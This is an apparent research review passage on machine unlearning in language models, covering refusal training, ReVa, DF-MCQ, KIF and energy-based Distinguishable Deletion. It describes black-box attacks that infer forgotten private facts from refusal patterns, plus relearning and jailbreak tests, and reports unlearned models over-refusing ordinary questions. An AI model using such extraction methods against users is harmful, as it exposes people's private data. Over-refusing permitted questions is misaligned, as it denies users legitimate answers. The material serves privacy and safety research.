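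The evidence that question-specific wording helps comes mostly from automated judges. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each reply's relevance to the question from 0 to 10. Across six models and two sizes of forget set, replies from their method averaged 7.9 to 9.0, while replies from models trained with DPO on generic refusals averaged 5.7 to 7.2. The two methods differ in much more than wording, so a closer comparison is with a filter that pasted in a generic refusal whenever a question named a forgotten author. On Llama-3.1-8B, the filter's replies scored about 7.1 for overall language quality, and the question-specific replies scored about 8.6.

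The judge's instructions account for part of that gap. They reserve the top relevance scores for refusals with "question-aware context" and assign a score of 4 or 5 to a refusal unrelated to the question. RULE's evaluation has a similar bias. Its helpfulness rubric lists "I'm not allowed to answer questions about Stephen King" as an example of the highest score and "I don't know" as an example of the lowest. RULE's helpfulness score rose from 35 to 72 out of 100 between its two training stages, but this isn't evidence for refusals that name the subject, because both stages used them. The second stage mainly made the model refuse more of the questions it should.

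People may still prefer a refusal that shows the model understood the question. Liu and colleagues also found that putting the name in the refusal can help the model keep answering questions about other people. But a larger pool does not by itself prevent over-refusal. Bae and colleagues also used their 229 sentences for IDK training. After ten rounds of deletion requests, the model replied "I haven't explored that subject" when asked for the singer Meghan Trainor's date of birth, although she was not among the people to be forgotten. When asked how many colours a rainbow has, it replied "I'm missing knowledge about that."

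A program, too, can recognise a refusal when the wording varies. To reward refusals automatically, Zhang and colleagues detected them with about a dozen groups of text patterns, which agreed with human labels in more than 95 per cent of sampled replies. The patterns cover plain statements of ignorance and idioms such as "drawing a blank" and "stumped". Anyone studying a model from outside could write a similar list in an afternoon.

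Some of the newer wording reveals more than "I don't know" would. Zhang and colleagues warn that unnatural or templated replies can show that unlearning has taken place. Yet a refusal that names Stephen King indicates that King himself is off limits, whereas a generic one might only mean that the model lacks a particular fact. One of Yang and colleagues' templates states that the question "has been flagged as non-answerable", and another states that the model might discuss it if copyright and privacy rules didn't apply.

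### How a refusal discloses a secret

*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, a study from September 2026, gives the example of a medical AI assistant that has unlearned the link between a patient and HIV treatment. Suppose the assistant still answers other questions about her, such as when her next appointment is and whether she is allergic to penicillin. When a receptionist asks whether she is being treated for HIV, it replies "I don't have that information", but it answers the same question about other patients with a plain no. The receptionist can guess from this difference that she is being treated for HIV, even though the assistant has revealed nothing from her file.

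A refusal reveals more when the question itself contains the secret. Refusing to give someone's phone number reveals only that the number is protected, which most people would have assumed. But a question that links a person to a treatment, or a company to its planned purchase of another, contains nearly everything an outsider wants to know, and refusing to answer it confirms that somebody thought the link worth removing.

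One refusal may be an accident, since these models also refuse questions they should answer. Repeated questions reduce that doubt. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the model refuses a question about a link it was trained to forget, and $p_0$ the probability that it refuses the same question about anyone else. After $n$ refusals, if the replies are independent,

$$\frac{P(\text{forgotten})}{P(\text{not forgotten})}\;=\;\text{odds before asking}\times\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{n}.$$

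As a made-up example, suppose the hospital has had this link removed for one patient in 200, and that $p_1$ is 0.9 and $p_0$ is 0.02. One refusal raises the probability that the link was removed for this patient from 0.5 to 18 per cent. A second refusal, to a reworded question, raises it to 91 per cent. Real replies to similar questions are not fully independent, so the probability would rise more slowly, but an observer can ask many questions.

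This formula does not depend on the refusal's wording, so randomly chosen sentences help only if they make some refusals hard to recognise, which would lower $p_1$ slightly.

### Recovering the forgotten questions

Earlier attacks on unlearned models mostly assumed that the attacker knew what the model had forgotten, or had a list of candidates that included it, and wanted to recover the answer or confirm the target. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts* instead describes an attack meant to identify the questions the model was trained to forget. Three of its five authors had earlier helped develop LUNAR, one of the methods it attacks.

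The researchers tested DPO with refusals, NPO and LUNAR on three models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B). They used data from TOFU, PISTOL's invented contracts and DUSK, a benchmark whose forget and retain sets overlap in content. In each dataset they picked one target, either a person (TOFU and DUSK) or an ordered pair of companies (PISTOL). They put some of the questions about the target in the forget set and left the rest in the retain set, reasoning that some facts about a person are public and others are private.

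The attacker in this study can read the model's written replies and has the retained questions, but has no access to the weights, the token probabilities, the original model or the forget set. An automatic search combines names and question forms from the retained questions, puts the combinations to the model, and looks for refusals. It then returns the name and a list of questions that the model was probably trained to forget.

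The search identified the right person or pair in every run with a single target. The table gives averages over the three methods and three models, with three runs of each combination.

| Dataset | Possible targets | Questions asked | Forgotten questions recovered | Returned questions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 71 | 500 | 86% | 68% |
| PISTOL | 552 | 1,000 | 95% | 66% |
| TOFU | 223 | 5,000 | 87% | 58% |

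A program with access to a commercial model can easily send it five thousand questions. On TOFU, a version that stopped once it was confident needed about half as many, whereas trying every combination of name and question would have taken about 800,000.

The last column shows that between a third and two fifths of the questions the search returned were not in the forget set. The researchers treat these errors as minor, since an attacker mainly wants to avoid missing any question that is in the set. But the errors also matter for privacy. If the model accidentally refuses to discuss a patient, people may wrongly suspect her of having a condition.

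The perfect identification rate comes from only three targets, each attacked many times, because each dataset had one fixed target in these runs (in TOFU, an invented author called Jaime Vasquez). The standard for counting a question as "recovered" was also loose. Llama-3-8B judged whether a returned question matched a forgotten one, under instructions to count any two questions about the same person and the same broad topic as a match. A question about someone's date of birth would match one about whether any record of the birth exists. The search therefore recovers the subjects a model was trained to avoid, which would be enough in the patient example, but not necessarily the exact questions.

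Another test had models forget two people at once, using two different pairs in each of TOFU and DUSK. The search always ranked the two forgotten people above everyone else, but an attacker who doesn't know how many people were forgotten has to decide where to cut off the list. The search found the right number in 26 of 36 runs, but in only four of nine for one of the TOFU pairs. The problem would be much harder for a company that handles thousands of deletion requests, and the study leaves that case open.

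The attack also depends on the retained questions. If the forgotten name appears nowhere in them, nothing leads the search to try it. Fully removing a private individual might therefore offer some protection against a stranger with no particular person in mind, but not against a neighbour or an employer, who already knows the name and can simply ask the model about it.

### Hiding the answer and hiding the subject

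Standard tests of unlearning measure whether the model still gives the true answer, not whether an outsider can tell which answers the developer wanted removed. The results show that a model can do very well on these tests while leaving the targeted answers easy to identify. On PISTOL, the NPO models' replies shared no words with the true answers (a ROUGE score of 0.000), yet the search recovered 96 per cent of the forgotten questions.

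Averaged over the three datasets, the methods left different patterns:

| Method | Forgotten questions recovered | Returned questions that were correct | Overlap of replies with true answers (ROUGE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with refusals | 97% | 59% | 0.23 |
| NPO | 94% | 53% | 0.04 |
| LUNAR | 78% | 80% | 0.12 |

Models trained with DPO and NPO refused many questions they had not been trained to forget, so the search returned those along with nearly all the forgotten ones. LUNAR models refused more narrowly, and the search missed more of the forgotten questions, especially on TOFU, where it recovered 67 per cent on average, with large differences between models. But four out of five of the questions it returned were forgotten ones, so an attacker could trust the results more than with DPO or NPO.

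The result for NPO seems odd because its loss doesn't train the model to refuse, though the paper wrongly groups it with methods that do. Chat models may drift towards denials when training makes the true answer unlikely. For example, one NPO model replied that there was no publicly available non-fiction by Ben-David. The search also counts a reply as a refusal if it is close enough in meaning to a set of reference refusals, so it may have picked up replies that were only vague or evasive. In either case, different behaviour on the forgotten questions is enough to expose the unlearning, even without refusal training.

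LUNAR's imitation of real ignorance comes closest to avoiding this difference. On Gemma-7B, it made the attack harder but did not stop it. A simpler version of the search, which used TOFU's original questions without first merging those with the same meaning, found the right author in only half of the runs, mainly because of LUNAR. The full version found the right author every time.

The study tested DPO with refusals, not plain IDK training. Plain IDK training would probably show a similar pattern, because both methods use the same kind of target reply and tend to make the model refuse neighbouring questions too. Plain IDK training might be easier to attack in one respect, because it trains the model only on the refusal.

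### Recognising an unlearned model from unrelated questions

An attacker may not know whether a model has been through unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen and colleagues asked whether the model's replies to questions unrelated to the forgotten material would reveal this. They took four chat models of 7 to 34 billion parameters and used RMU on one copy of each and NPO on another to make them forget the hazardous WMDP material. They did not test IDK training or any other method that trains a model to refuse.

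For each pair of original and unlearned models, researchers trained a small classifier to tell the two apart from their written replies. Half of the training replies answered WMDP questions, and the other half answered questions from MMLU, a general exam. They then tested the classifier on replies to new questions from both sources and to everyday requests from the UltraChat collection. Random guessing would be right half the time.

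NPO was easy to detect. On Zephyr-7B, the classifier was right 99 to 100 per cent of the time for every kind of question, because NPO had visibly damaged the model's replies even on unrelated subjects. RMU makes a more local change, and its traces in the text depended on the model:

| Model after RMU | Hazardous questions | General exam questions | Everyday requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 79% | 68% |
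| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% | 77% | 65% |
| Yi-34B | 94% | 96% | 87% |

On Zephyr-7B, the classifier was right on only 54 per cent of the general exam questions, barely better than chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to detect, but the four models come from different families, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of their other differences.

Detection was much more reliable when the classifier used the model's final activations instead of its text. It was then nearly perfect even for RMU on Zephyr-7B, though users of a hosted chatbot can't access activations.

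The classifiers had advantages that an outsider might lack. They learned from labelled replies by both versions of the same model, and when Chen and colleagues trained them only on replies to hazardous questions, accuracy on the general exam fell to between 52 and 61 per cent. Classifiers also transferred unevenly to other models, even when they used activations. One trained on Zephyr-7B was right 99 per cent of the time on Yi-34B, but one trained on Llama-3.1-8B was right only 49 to 58 per cent of the time on the other three models. The main comparisons were between a model and its own unlearned copy, so they don't show how well a classifier could distinguish unlearning from the other fine-tuning that companies routinely do.

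Knowing that a model has unlearned something is much less informative than knowing what it has unlearned. Chen and colleagues think it mainly helps an attacker choose where to focus effort, for instance on retraining a public model to bring the knowledge back. They also tried to tell whether a given question belonged to the forgotten subject when the model was already known to be unlearned. They were right more than 70 per cent of the time, using how confident and how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts* obtained the same information from refusals, but this method doesn't require the model to refuse.

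These results are at best suggestive for IDK training. An observer wouldn't need a classifier to detect unlearning in a model that refuses to say where the Eiffel Tower is. With a well-chosen retain loss, the model might answer unrelated questions almost exactly as before, so those answers might reveal very little. But anyone who found the right questions about the forget set would still see the refusals.

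### Whether broader refusal is a defence

Refusing more questions would make the target of a narrow refusal harder to identify. This would raise $p_0$ in the earlier formula, the rate at which the model refuses comparable questions about other people. With $p_0$ at 0.5 instead of 0.02, an observer would need 13 refusals rather than two to reach the same 91 per cent. The observer could therefore still identify the target, and the model would refuse half of the legitimate questions.

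The PISTOL results show roughly this effect. The models also refused questions about neighbouring companies and about the same pair in reverse order, and these extra refusals sometimes misled cruder attacks. Asking all 18,216 possible questions and picking the most refused pair found the right one in 89 per cent of runs, while asking 1,000 at random found it in only 30 per cent. The full search still succeeded every time, because it went back to the leading candidates and compared them on the same questions. Accidental over-refusal does little to hide the target, because it tends to be strongest nearby and so can guide an attacker towards it.

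*Extracting Forgotten Prompts* concludes that neither broader refusal nor random wording is likely to be sufficient, although it did not train any models with these defences. In principle, a defence would work if an outsider could not tell from the replies whether a question was in the forget set. In the formula, $p_1$ would then equal $p_0$, and a refusal would carry no information. Yuan and colleagues' worst models came close to this by refusing nearly everything, which made them useless. Planted false facts like MEOW's avoid the telltale refusal, but a false statement about a patient's treatment could be dangerous.

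One kind of broad refusal does protect the patient in the example. The hospital could have the assistant decline questions about HIV treatment for every patient, whether or not anyone has asked for deletion. The assistant would then give the same reply about her as about any other patient. The model wouldn't have to unlearn individual facts, only follow a rule about a category of questions. This works only if it follows the rule equally for everyone. Doctors who need the information would have to look it up in the records.

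## Removing the knowledge first and training the refusal afterwards

A rule that covers every patient can hide a secret, but it leaves the facts in the model, as refusal training mostly does. A developer who wants the facts gone can first damage or remove the knowledge, then train the model to say it doesn't know. If the removal works, "I don't know" is true, and changing the prompt can't recover the facts.

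The alternative is to keep a single step and make the refusal harder to bypass. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) does this with JensUn++. During training, this method places a random opening of the true answer after the question and still sets a refusal as the target. Every position in that opening also gets the first word of the refusal as its target. In the earlier three-token example, the model would learn to switch to "I don't know" after "Mostly" as well as at the start. This fixes the most obvious weakness in IDK training, but the loss still doesn't require the model to forget the fact.

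*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* puts forgetting and refusal in separate parts of the training objective instead of training them one after the other. The model learns to refuse by copying refusals from a model told to act ignorant, while separate loss terms suppress the words of the answer and preserve other answers. Forced-choice, permutation and adversarial tests, which examine only the model's answers, found no sign that the knowledge remained.

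### RMU followed by IDK training

Gu and colleagues, who built the honesty benchmark, tried the simplest two-step combination on Zephyr-7B-beta. They started from a version that had unlearned WMDP's biology material with RMU, which had reduced its multiple-choice accuracy to close to chance. They then gave it IDK training with the answer-preservation loss. Each pass used 4,800 questions paired with refusals and 2,200 ordinary questions.

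After RMU alone, the model declined 1.4 per cent of the open questions, slightly fewer than before unlearning, and tended to make things up. For example, when asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that left the market because of its risks to the heart, it invented a description. Adding IDK training raised the refusal rate to 63 per cent. But when the tester asked whether the model was really sure it didn't know, it stood by only 41 per cent of those refusals, which means the model refused both times on just 26 per cent of the questions.

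If a model given only IDK training abandons its refusal on the second question, an easy explanation is that it still knows the answer. RMU weakens that explanation, yet the refusals after RMU were nearly as fragile as those of another model given IDK training alone, which stood by 35 per cent of them. The instability therefore seems to come largely from the refusal training, which teaches the model to answer one kind of question with one kind of sentence and doesn't cover questions about the refusal itself. A model that lacks some knowledge can learn to say so without basing the statement on that lack.

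Guo and colleagues' retraining test weakens this reading, because it showed that low accuracy after RMU doesn't mean the knowledge is gone. Some of the remaining knowledge might still influence the model's yes-or-no answer to the second question.

### ReVa: a refusal as the target for the activations

Gu and colleagues' own method, ReVa (refusal-vector alignment), replaces the refusal sentences with a target inside the model. It has four steps.

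1. Run RMU, or another method that scrambles activations, on the forget set.
2. Write 20 questions that nobody could expect the model to answer, about impossible events, undiscovered things or unknown people. One asks how many neurons there are in the brain of a particular John Smith from Springfield, Illinois. Instruct the model to admit when it doesn't know.
3. Record the model's activations just before it begins each reply and average them over the 20 questions. This gives one refusal vector $r$ per layer.
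4. Train the model so that forget-set text produces activations close to that vector at a chosen layer.

With $M_\theta^{(l)}(t;x)$ for the activation at layer $l$ on token $t$ of a text $x$, and $L(x)$ for the number of tokens, the loss for the last step is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReVa}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t\in x}\big\lVert M_\theta^{(l)}(t;x)-c\,r\big\rVert_2^2\right].$$

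The constant $c$ sets the length of the target, and Gu and colleagues use 0.8. A heavily weighted retain loss on Wikipedia text keeps other activations from changing much. The formula is RMU's loss with the refusal vector in place of a random one. ReVa also resembles LUNAR, but ReVa pulls all forget-set activations towards a single point, while LUNAR preserves the differences between them.

The training text is ordinary prose about biology and contains no refusals, so any refusal has to come from behaviour the model already has. The table compares the results on Zephyr. BLUR is the variant of RMU from the honesty benchmark.

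| Method | Refused at first | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then IDK training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

ReVa produced about as many first refusals as IDK training, but the model maintained three quarters of them when ReVa followed RMU and 98 per cent when it followed BLUR. ReVa also did less damage to general knowledge. The model answered 1,592 questions correctly on a test of world knowledge after RMU and ReVa, compared with 1,591 before unlearning and 1,512 after RMU and IDK training. More than a third of the hazardous questions still produced no refusal.

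The refusals are also not fully stable. In a longer test, Gu and colleagues asked a ReVa model each question and followed it with paraphrases over five rounds. The refusal rate fell by about a fifth each round, from 64 per cent to 52, 41, 32 and finally 25, with no sign of levelling off. A user who keeps asking will therefore usually get some other reply, which may well be wrong given the model's low accuracy.

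ReVa is much faster than IDK training. It took about 6 minutes to train on two GPUs, compared with 4 for RMU and 211 for IDK training. Even if the 6 minutes exclude the RMU step that comes first, the two together take about a twentieth of the time IDK training does.

Its clear weakness is multiple-choice questions. After RMU and ReVa, the model got 31 per cent of the four-option questions right, down from 65, so it had little basis for choosing an answer. Yet it rarely chose "I don't know" when that was a fifth option. Gu and colleagues report a rate of 7 per cent in one table and 3 per cent in another for what appears to be the same model. In the second table, the model picked an irrelevant sentence about the weather just as often. Moving the activations towards a refusal evidently changed how the model begins a free reply, but did not give it a general ability to recognise what it doesn't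 know.

Gu and colleagues also ran ReVa without RMU, and the model then refused only about 2 per cent of the questions. They conclude that the knowledge must be removed first. But accuracy on the biology questions and on general exams hardly changed either, so the settings that suit a model already disturbed by RMU may have been too weak for an intact one. LUNAR, which uses a similar method, does get intact models to refuse.

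The only evidence that ReVa's models have lost the knowledge is their answers. Gu and colleagues did not test relearning, which they list as a limitation, so it is unknown whether the refusals would persist after brief retraining.

### DF-MCQ: refusals without refusal training

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, try to remove a model's knowledge before getting it to refuse. They picture that knowledge as a graph in which links connect people to facts, such as the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach to his birthplace, Rantzau. They argue that many unlearning methods only add misleading links, such as one from Wattenbach to Berlin, which they call obfuscation. The original link is still there, and a question that rules out the false answers may recover the true one.

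Real unlearning, on their definition, leaves the model as uncertain about the fact as a model that never saw it:

$$H_\theta(Y\mid X,R;\,D)\approx H_\theta(Y\mid X,R;\,D\setminus F).$$

$H$ is the entropy of the possible answers $Y$ for a person $X$ and a relation $R$ such as "born in". $D$ is the training data and $F$ is the fact to forget. The paper adds a second condition that a refusal should be the model's most likely reply after real unlearning, because a modern chat model that doesn't hallucinate will decline when it has no answer.

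Their method, DF-MCQ, tries to create this uncertainty directly. The model writes 20 passages about the person, and a prompt turns them into 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. Training then makes the model indifferent between the options. For each question $X_i$, the loss is

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[P_\theta(c\mid X_i)\,\Vert\,\hat P(c\mid X_i)\big],$$

where $P_\theta$ is the model's distribution over the option letters $c$ and $\hat P$ is a flat one. Suppose there are five options and the model gives B a probability of 0.96 and each of the others 0.01. The loss is then about 1.39. It reaches its floor of zero when every letter has a probability of 0.2. The method doesn't need to know which option is right, because it flattens whatever preference the model has. A similar loss on questions about 100 celebrities keeps the model's answers about other people close to the original.

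Sun and colleagues tested this on ten real people, two at a time, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared it with the method from *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, which trains the model on passages about other people with the names swapped.

| Method | Refused | Overlap with true answers (ROUGE) | Overlap, other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0% | 53 | 91 |
| NPO | 0% | 35 | 77 |
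| Swapped names | 9% | 21 | 90 |
| DF-MCQ | 93% | 11 | 90 |

The name-swapping model described Wattenbach as the Chancellor of Germany, while the DF-MCQ model responded that it couldn't find any information on a person of that name. On Qwen2.5-7B, DF-MCQ reached a refusal rate of 88 per cent, but only after Sun and colleagues increased the number of trainable weights.

The training data contains no refusals and the loss does not reward them, but Sun and colleagues selected for refusal when tuning the method. After each pass, they asked the model for a passage about the person, and they adjusted the learning rate so that it would reply that it had no information.

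### Is a refusal a sign of removal?

Sun and colleagues treat refusal as an indication that the knowledge is gone. But their definition implies only that a well-behaved model should refuse when it has lost a fact, not that a model that refuses has lost it. Xiang and colleagues recovered answers from models that refused. Lacking a fact doesn't guarantee refusal either, since TOFU's retain model mostly made up answers.

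The refusals from DF-MCQ are still better evidence of unlearning than those from IDK training. A model trained to refuse will do so whether or not it knows the answer, but DF-MCQ doesn't train refusals, so the model was giving its usual response to an unfamiliar name. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, flattening the model's probabilities across multiple-choice answers also changed its replies to open questions. Refusal training on plain questions had barely any effect on multiple choice.

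It also changed answers to yes-or-no questions. Sun and colleagues told the model it had to answer yes or no, then suggested true and false answers to questions about the person. The table gives the share of suggestions the model accepted.

| Suggested answer | Before unlearning | After DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 78% |
| False, used in the name-swapping training | 30% | 58% |
| False, not used there | 48% | 66% |

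The model had become inclined to say yes in general, so its agreement with 78 per cent of the true answers doesn't show that it retained the knowledge. It also said yes about 75 per cent of the time to another set of false answers, taken from the options in DF-MCQ's training questions. The gap between its rates of agreement with true and false suggestions shrank from at least 52 percentage points to between 3 and 20. There were only 23 true suggestions, too few to tell whether the remaining gap is real.

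The multiple-choice results are less informative because DF-MCQ trains on that format. Accuracy fell to 19 per cent with five options, about what guessing would give. The model also got worse at questions from the same Wikipedia articles that it should still have been able to answer. Its multiple-choice accuracy on these fell from 77 to 63 per cent, a larger drop than with name swapping.

Sun and colleagues argue that their training removes knowledge because the option letters take up nearly all the probability, so flattening them flattens the model's whole output. They suggest that deleting the link is then the easiest thing for training to do. This is a conjecture, and another solution looks just as easy. The model could learn to treat "Wilhelm Wattenbach" as a stranger's name and keep everything it knows about him, with the name no longer retrieving that knowledge. LUNAR produces something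 like this on purpose. Both solutions would give flat letter probabilities and a refusal, so questioning the model can't easily distinguish them. Sun and colleagues did not retrain the model or train probes on its activations, so their evidence comes entirely from outputs. They also accept that there is no clear boundary between obfuscation and unlearning.

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, try to draw that boundary with a measurement. Their method, KIF, finds a direction $d$ in the activations that is characteristic of a person and reduces it while the model runs:

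$$h' = h+\alpha\,\langle h,d\rangle\,d .$$

With $d$ of length 1 and $\alpha=-1$, this removes the component of the activation $h$ along $d$ and leaves the rest unchanged. A form of DPO then trains the model on the resulting refusals paired with the original answers, with further penalties for stating the facts or the person's name. The removal is temporary, and the training is meant to make the forgetting permanent.

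When the model rarely names the person, Mahmood and colleagues call the result erasure if a score for the name's probability early in the reply is below 1, and obfuscation if it is higher. Of the two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama scored 0.07 and Qwen scored 11, though neither named the person in more than 4 per cent of replies. The score reveals a difference that isn't visible in the text of the replies, but it still measures output, and the training lowers it directly by penalising the name. On TOFU's 10 per cent forget set, KIF reached a forget quality of 0.99 with no loss of utility. Mahmood and colleagues could not test whether jailbreaks or later fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

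### Distinguishable Deletion and the energy score

Yang and colleagues separate the two jobs most completely. Their training changes the model so that forget-set questions leave a measurable trace, and a check outside the model then turns that trace into a refusal. The trace is a quantity from physics called free energy. For a question $x$, a partial reply $y_{<i}$ and logits $z$ over the vocabulary $V$, it is

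$$E_\theta(x,y_{<i})=-T\log\sum_{v\in V}e^{z(v)/T},$$

with the temperature $T$ set to 1. The sum is the denominator of the formula that turns logits into probabilities. One very high logit makes the energy low, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model has an answer. High energy means that no token stands out by the size of its logit, as when a model is picking words more or less at random.

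The interpretation has a gap, because adding the same number to every logit shifts the energy but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Three made-up cases with a three-token vocabulary illustrate this.

| Logits | Probability of the top token | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | −10.0 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.33 | −3.1 |
| 2, −6, −7 | 0.9995 | −2.0 |

The model in the last row is as confident in its answer as the model in the first row, but it has higher energy than the model in the middle row, whose answer is a guess. High energy alone therefore can't establish that knowledge has been removed, so other measurements are needed.

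Training pushes the energy of forget-set answers above one boundary and keeps the energy of retain-set answers below another. Yang and colleagues take both boundaries from the original model. At each position, they sort its logits and compute the energy of the lower half alone, which gives the forget boundary $m_F$. The upper half gives the retain boundary $m_R$. Since the largest logits dominate the sum, $m_R$ is close to the energy the model had already, so the retain condition amounts to staying put. The forget condition asks for the energy the model would have if its preferred half of the vocabulary didn't exist. The loss, added to ordinary training on the retain set, is

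$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{energy}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\sum_i\max\big(m_F^i-E_\theta^i,0\big)^2+\mathbb{E}_{D_R}\sum_j\max\big(E_\theta^j-m_R^j,0\big)^2 .$$

Each term is zero once the energy is on the right side of its boundary, so training has a natural place to stop.

In use, the model writes a reply, and the system then averages the five highest energies in it and compares the result with a threshold halfway between the average boundaries. If the result is above the threshold, the system replaces the reply with a refusal template. On Llama-3.2-3B with TOFU's 5 per cent forget set, the forgotten questions had an average energy of −12 and the retained ones −29. The threshold was about −21, and every forgotten question was above it and every retained question below it.

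The refusal is therefore not in the weights, and the model never learns to say that it lacks knowledge. As with Bae and colleagues' detector, anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the check and use whatever knowledge the training did not remove.

By the usual measures, that was very little. These are the scores out of 10 for Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU's 10 per cent forget set:

| Method | Forgetting | Retention | Language quality |
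|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.1 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| DPO with refusals | 6.1 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| NPO | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| RMU | 6.9 | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| Distinguishable Deletion | 9.5 | 7.4 | 8.7 |

The language score mostly reflects the refusal templates. The forgetting score is more meaningful because part of it comes from probabilities that no template can affect. The model gave reworded true answers a probability of 0.0002, compared with 0.38 after DPO. The true answers had therefore become improbable, which also resolves the concern about energy for TOFU.

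Zephyr's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 65 to 26 per cent, about the level of guessing. Its score on MMLU, a general exam, fell from 59 to 53 per cent, a smaller drop than with any rival method in the comparison. The rival methods may have had poor settings, though. Yang and colleagues report an MMLU score of 49 per cent for RMU, one of the rivals, while Gu and colleagues measured 57.5 per cent on a published RMU version of the same model.

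Yang and colleagues tested robustness in three ways. They translated the TOFU questions into French, added two role-playing jailbreak prompts before the questions, and retrained the unlearned model for one pass on the forget set. The translation and the jailbreaks made hardly any difference on Llama-3.2-3B. Retraining had a larger effect, raising the probability of reworded true answers on the 5 per cent forget set from 0.01 to 0.07, though this was still far below the original 0.99.

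The model recovered more knowledge of the Harry Potter books, which MUSE uses as a second benchmark. The table shows scores before and after retraining, first for reciting the text word for word and then for answering questions about it. The original model scored 99.6 on recitation and 58.3 on questions.

| Method | Reciting | Answering |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0 → 36 | 0 → 43 |
| NPO | 10 → 69 | 13 → 46 |
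| RMU | 5 → 42 | 19 → 36 |
| Distinguishable Deletion | 0 → 13 | 0 → 16 |

Distinguishable Deletion resisted retraining best, but a single pass still restored over a quarter of the model's original question-answering score. It is hard to say how much of that knowledge had stayed in the weights, because the retraining used the forget set itself and so taught the model the answers again. The comparison doesn't include a retain model given the same pass, which would have shown how much a model can learn from that pass alone. Deeb and Roger's version of the test, which retrains the model on some facts and tests it on others, would separate recovered knowledge from new learning.
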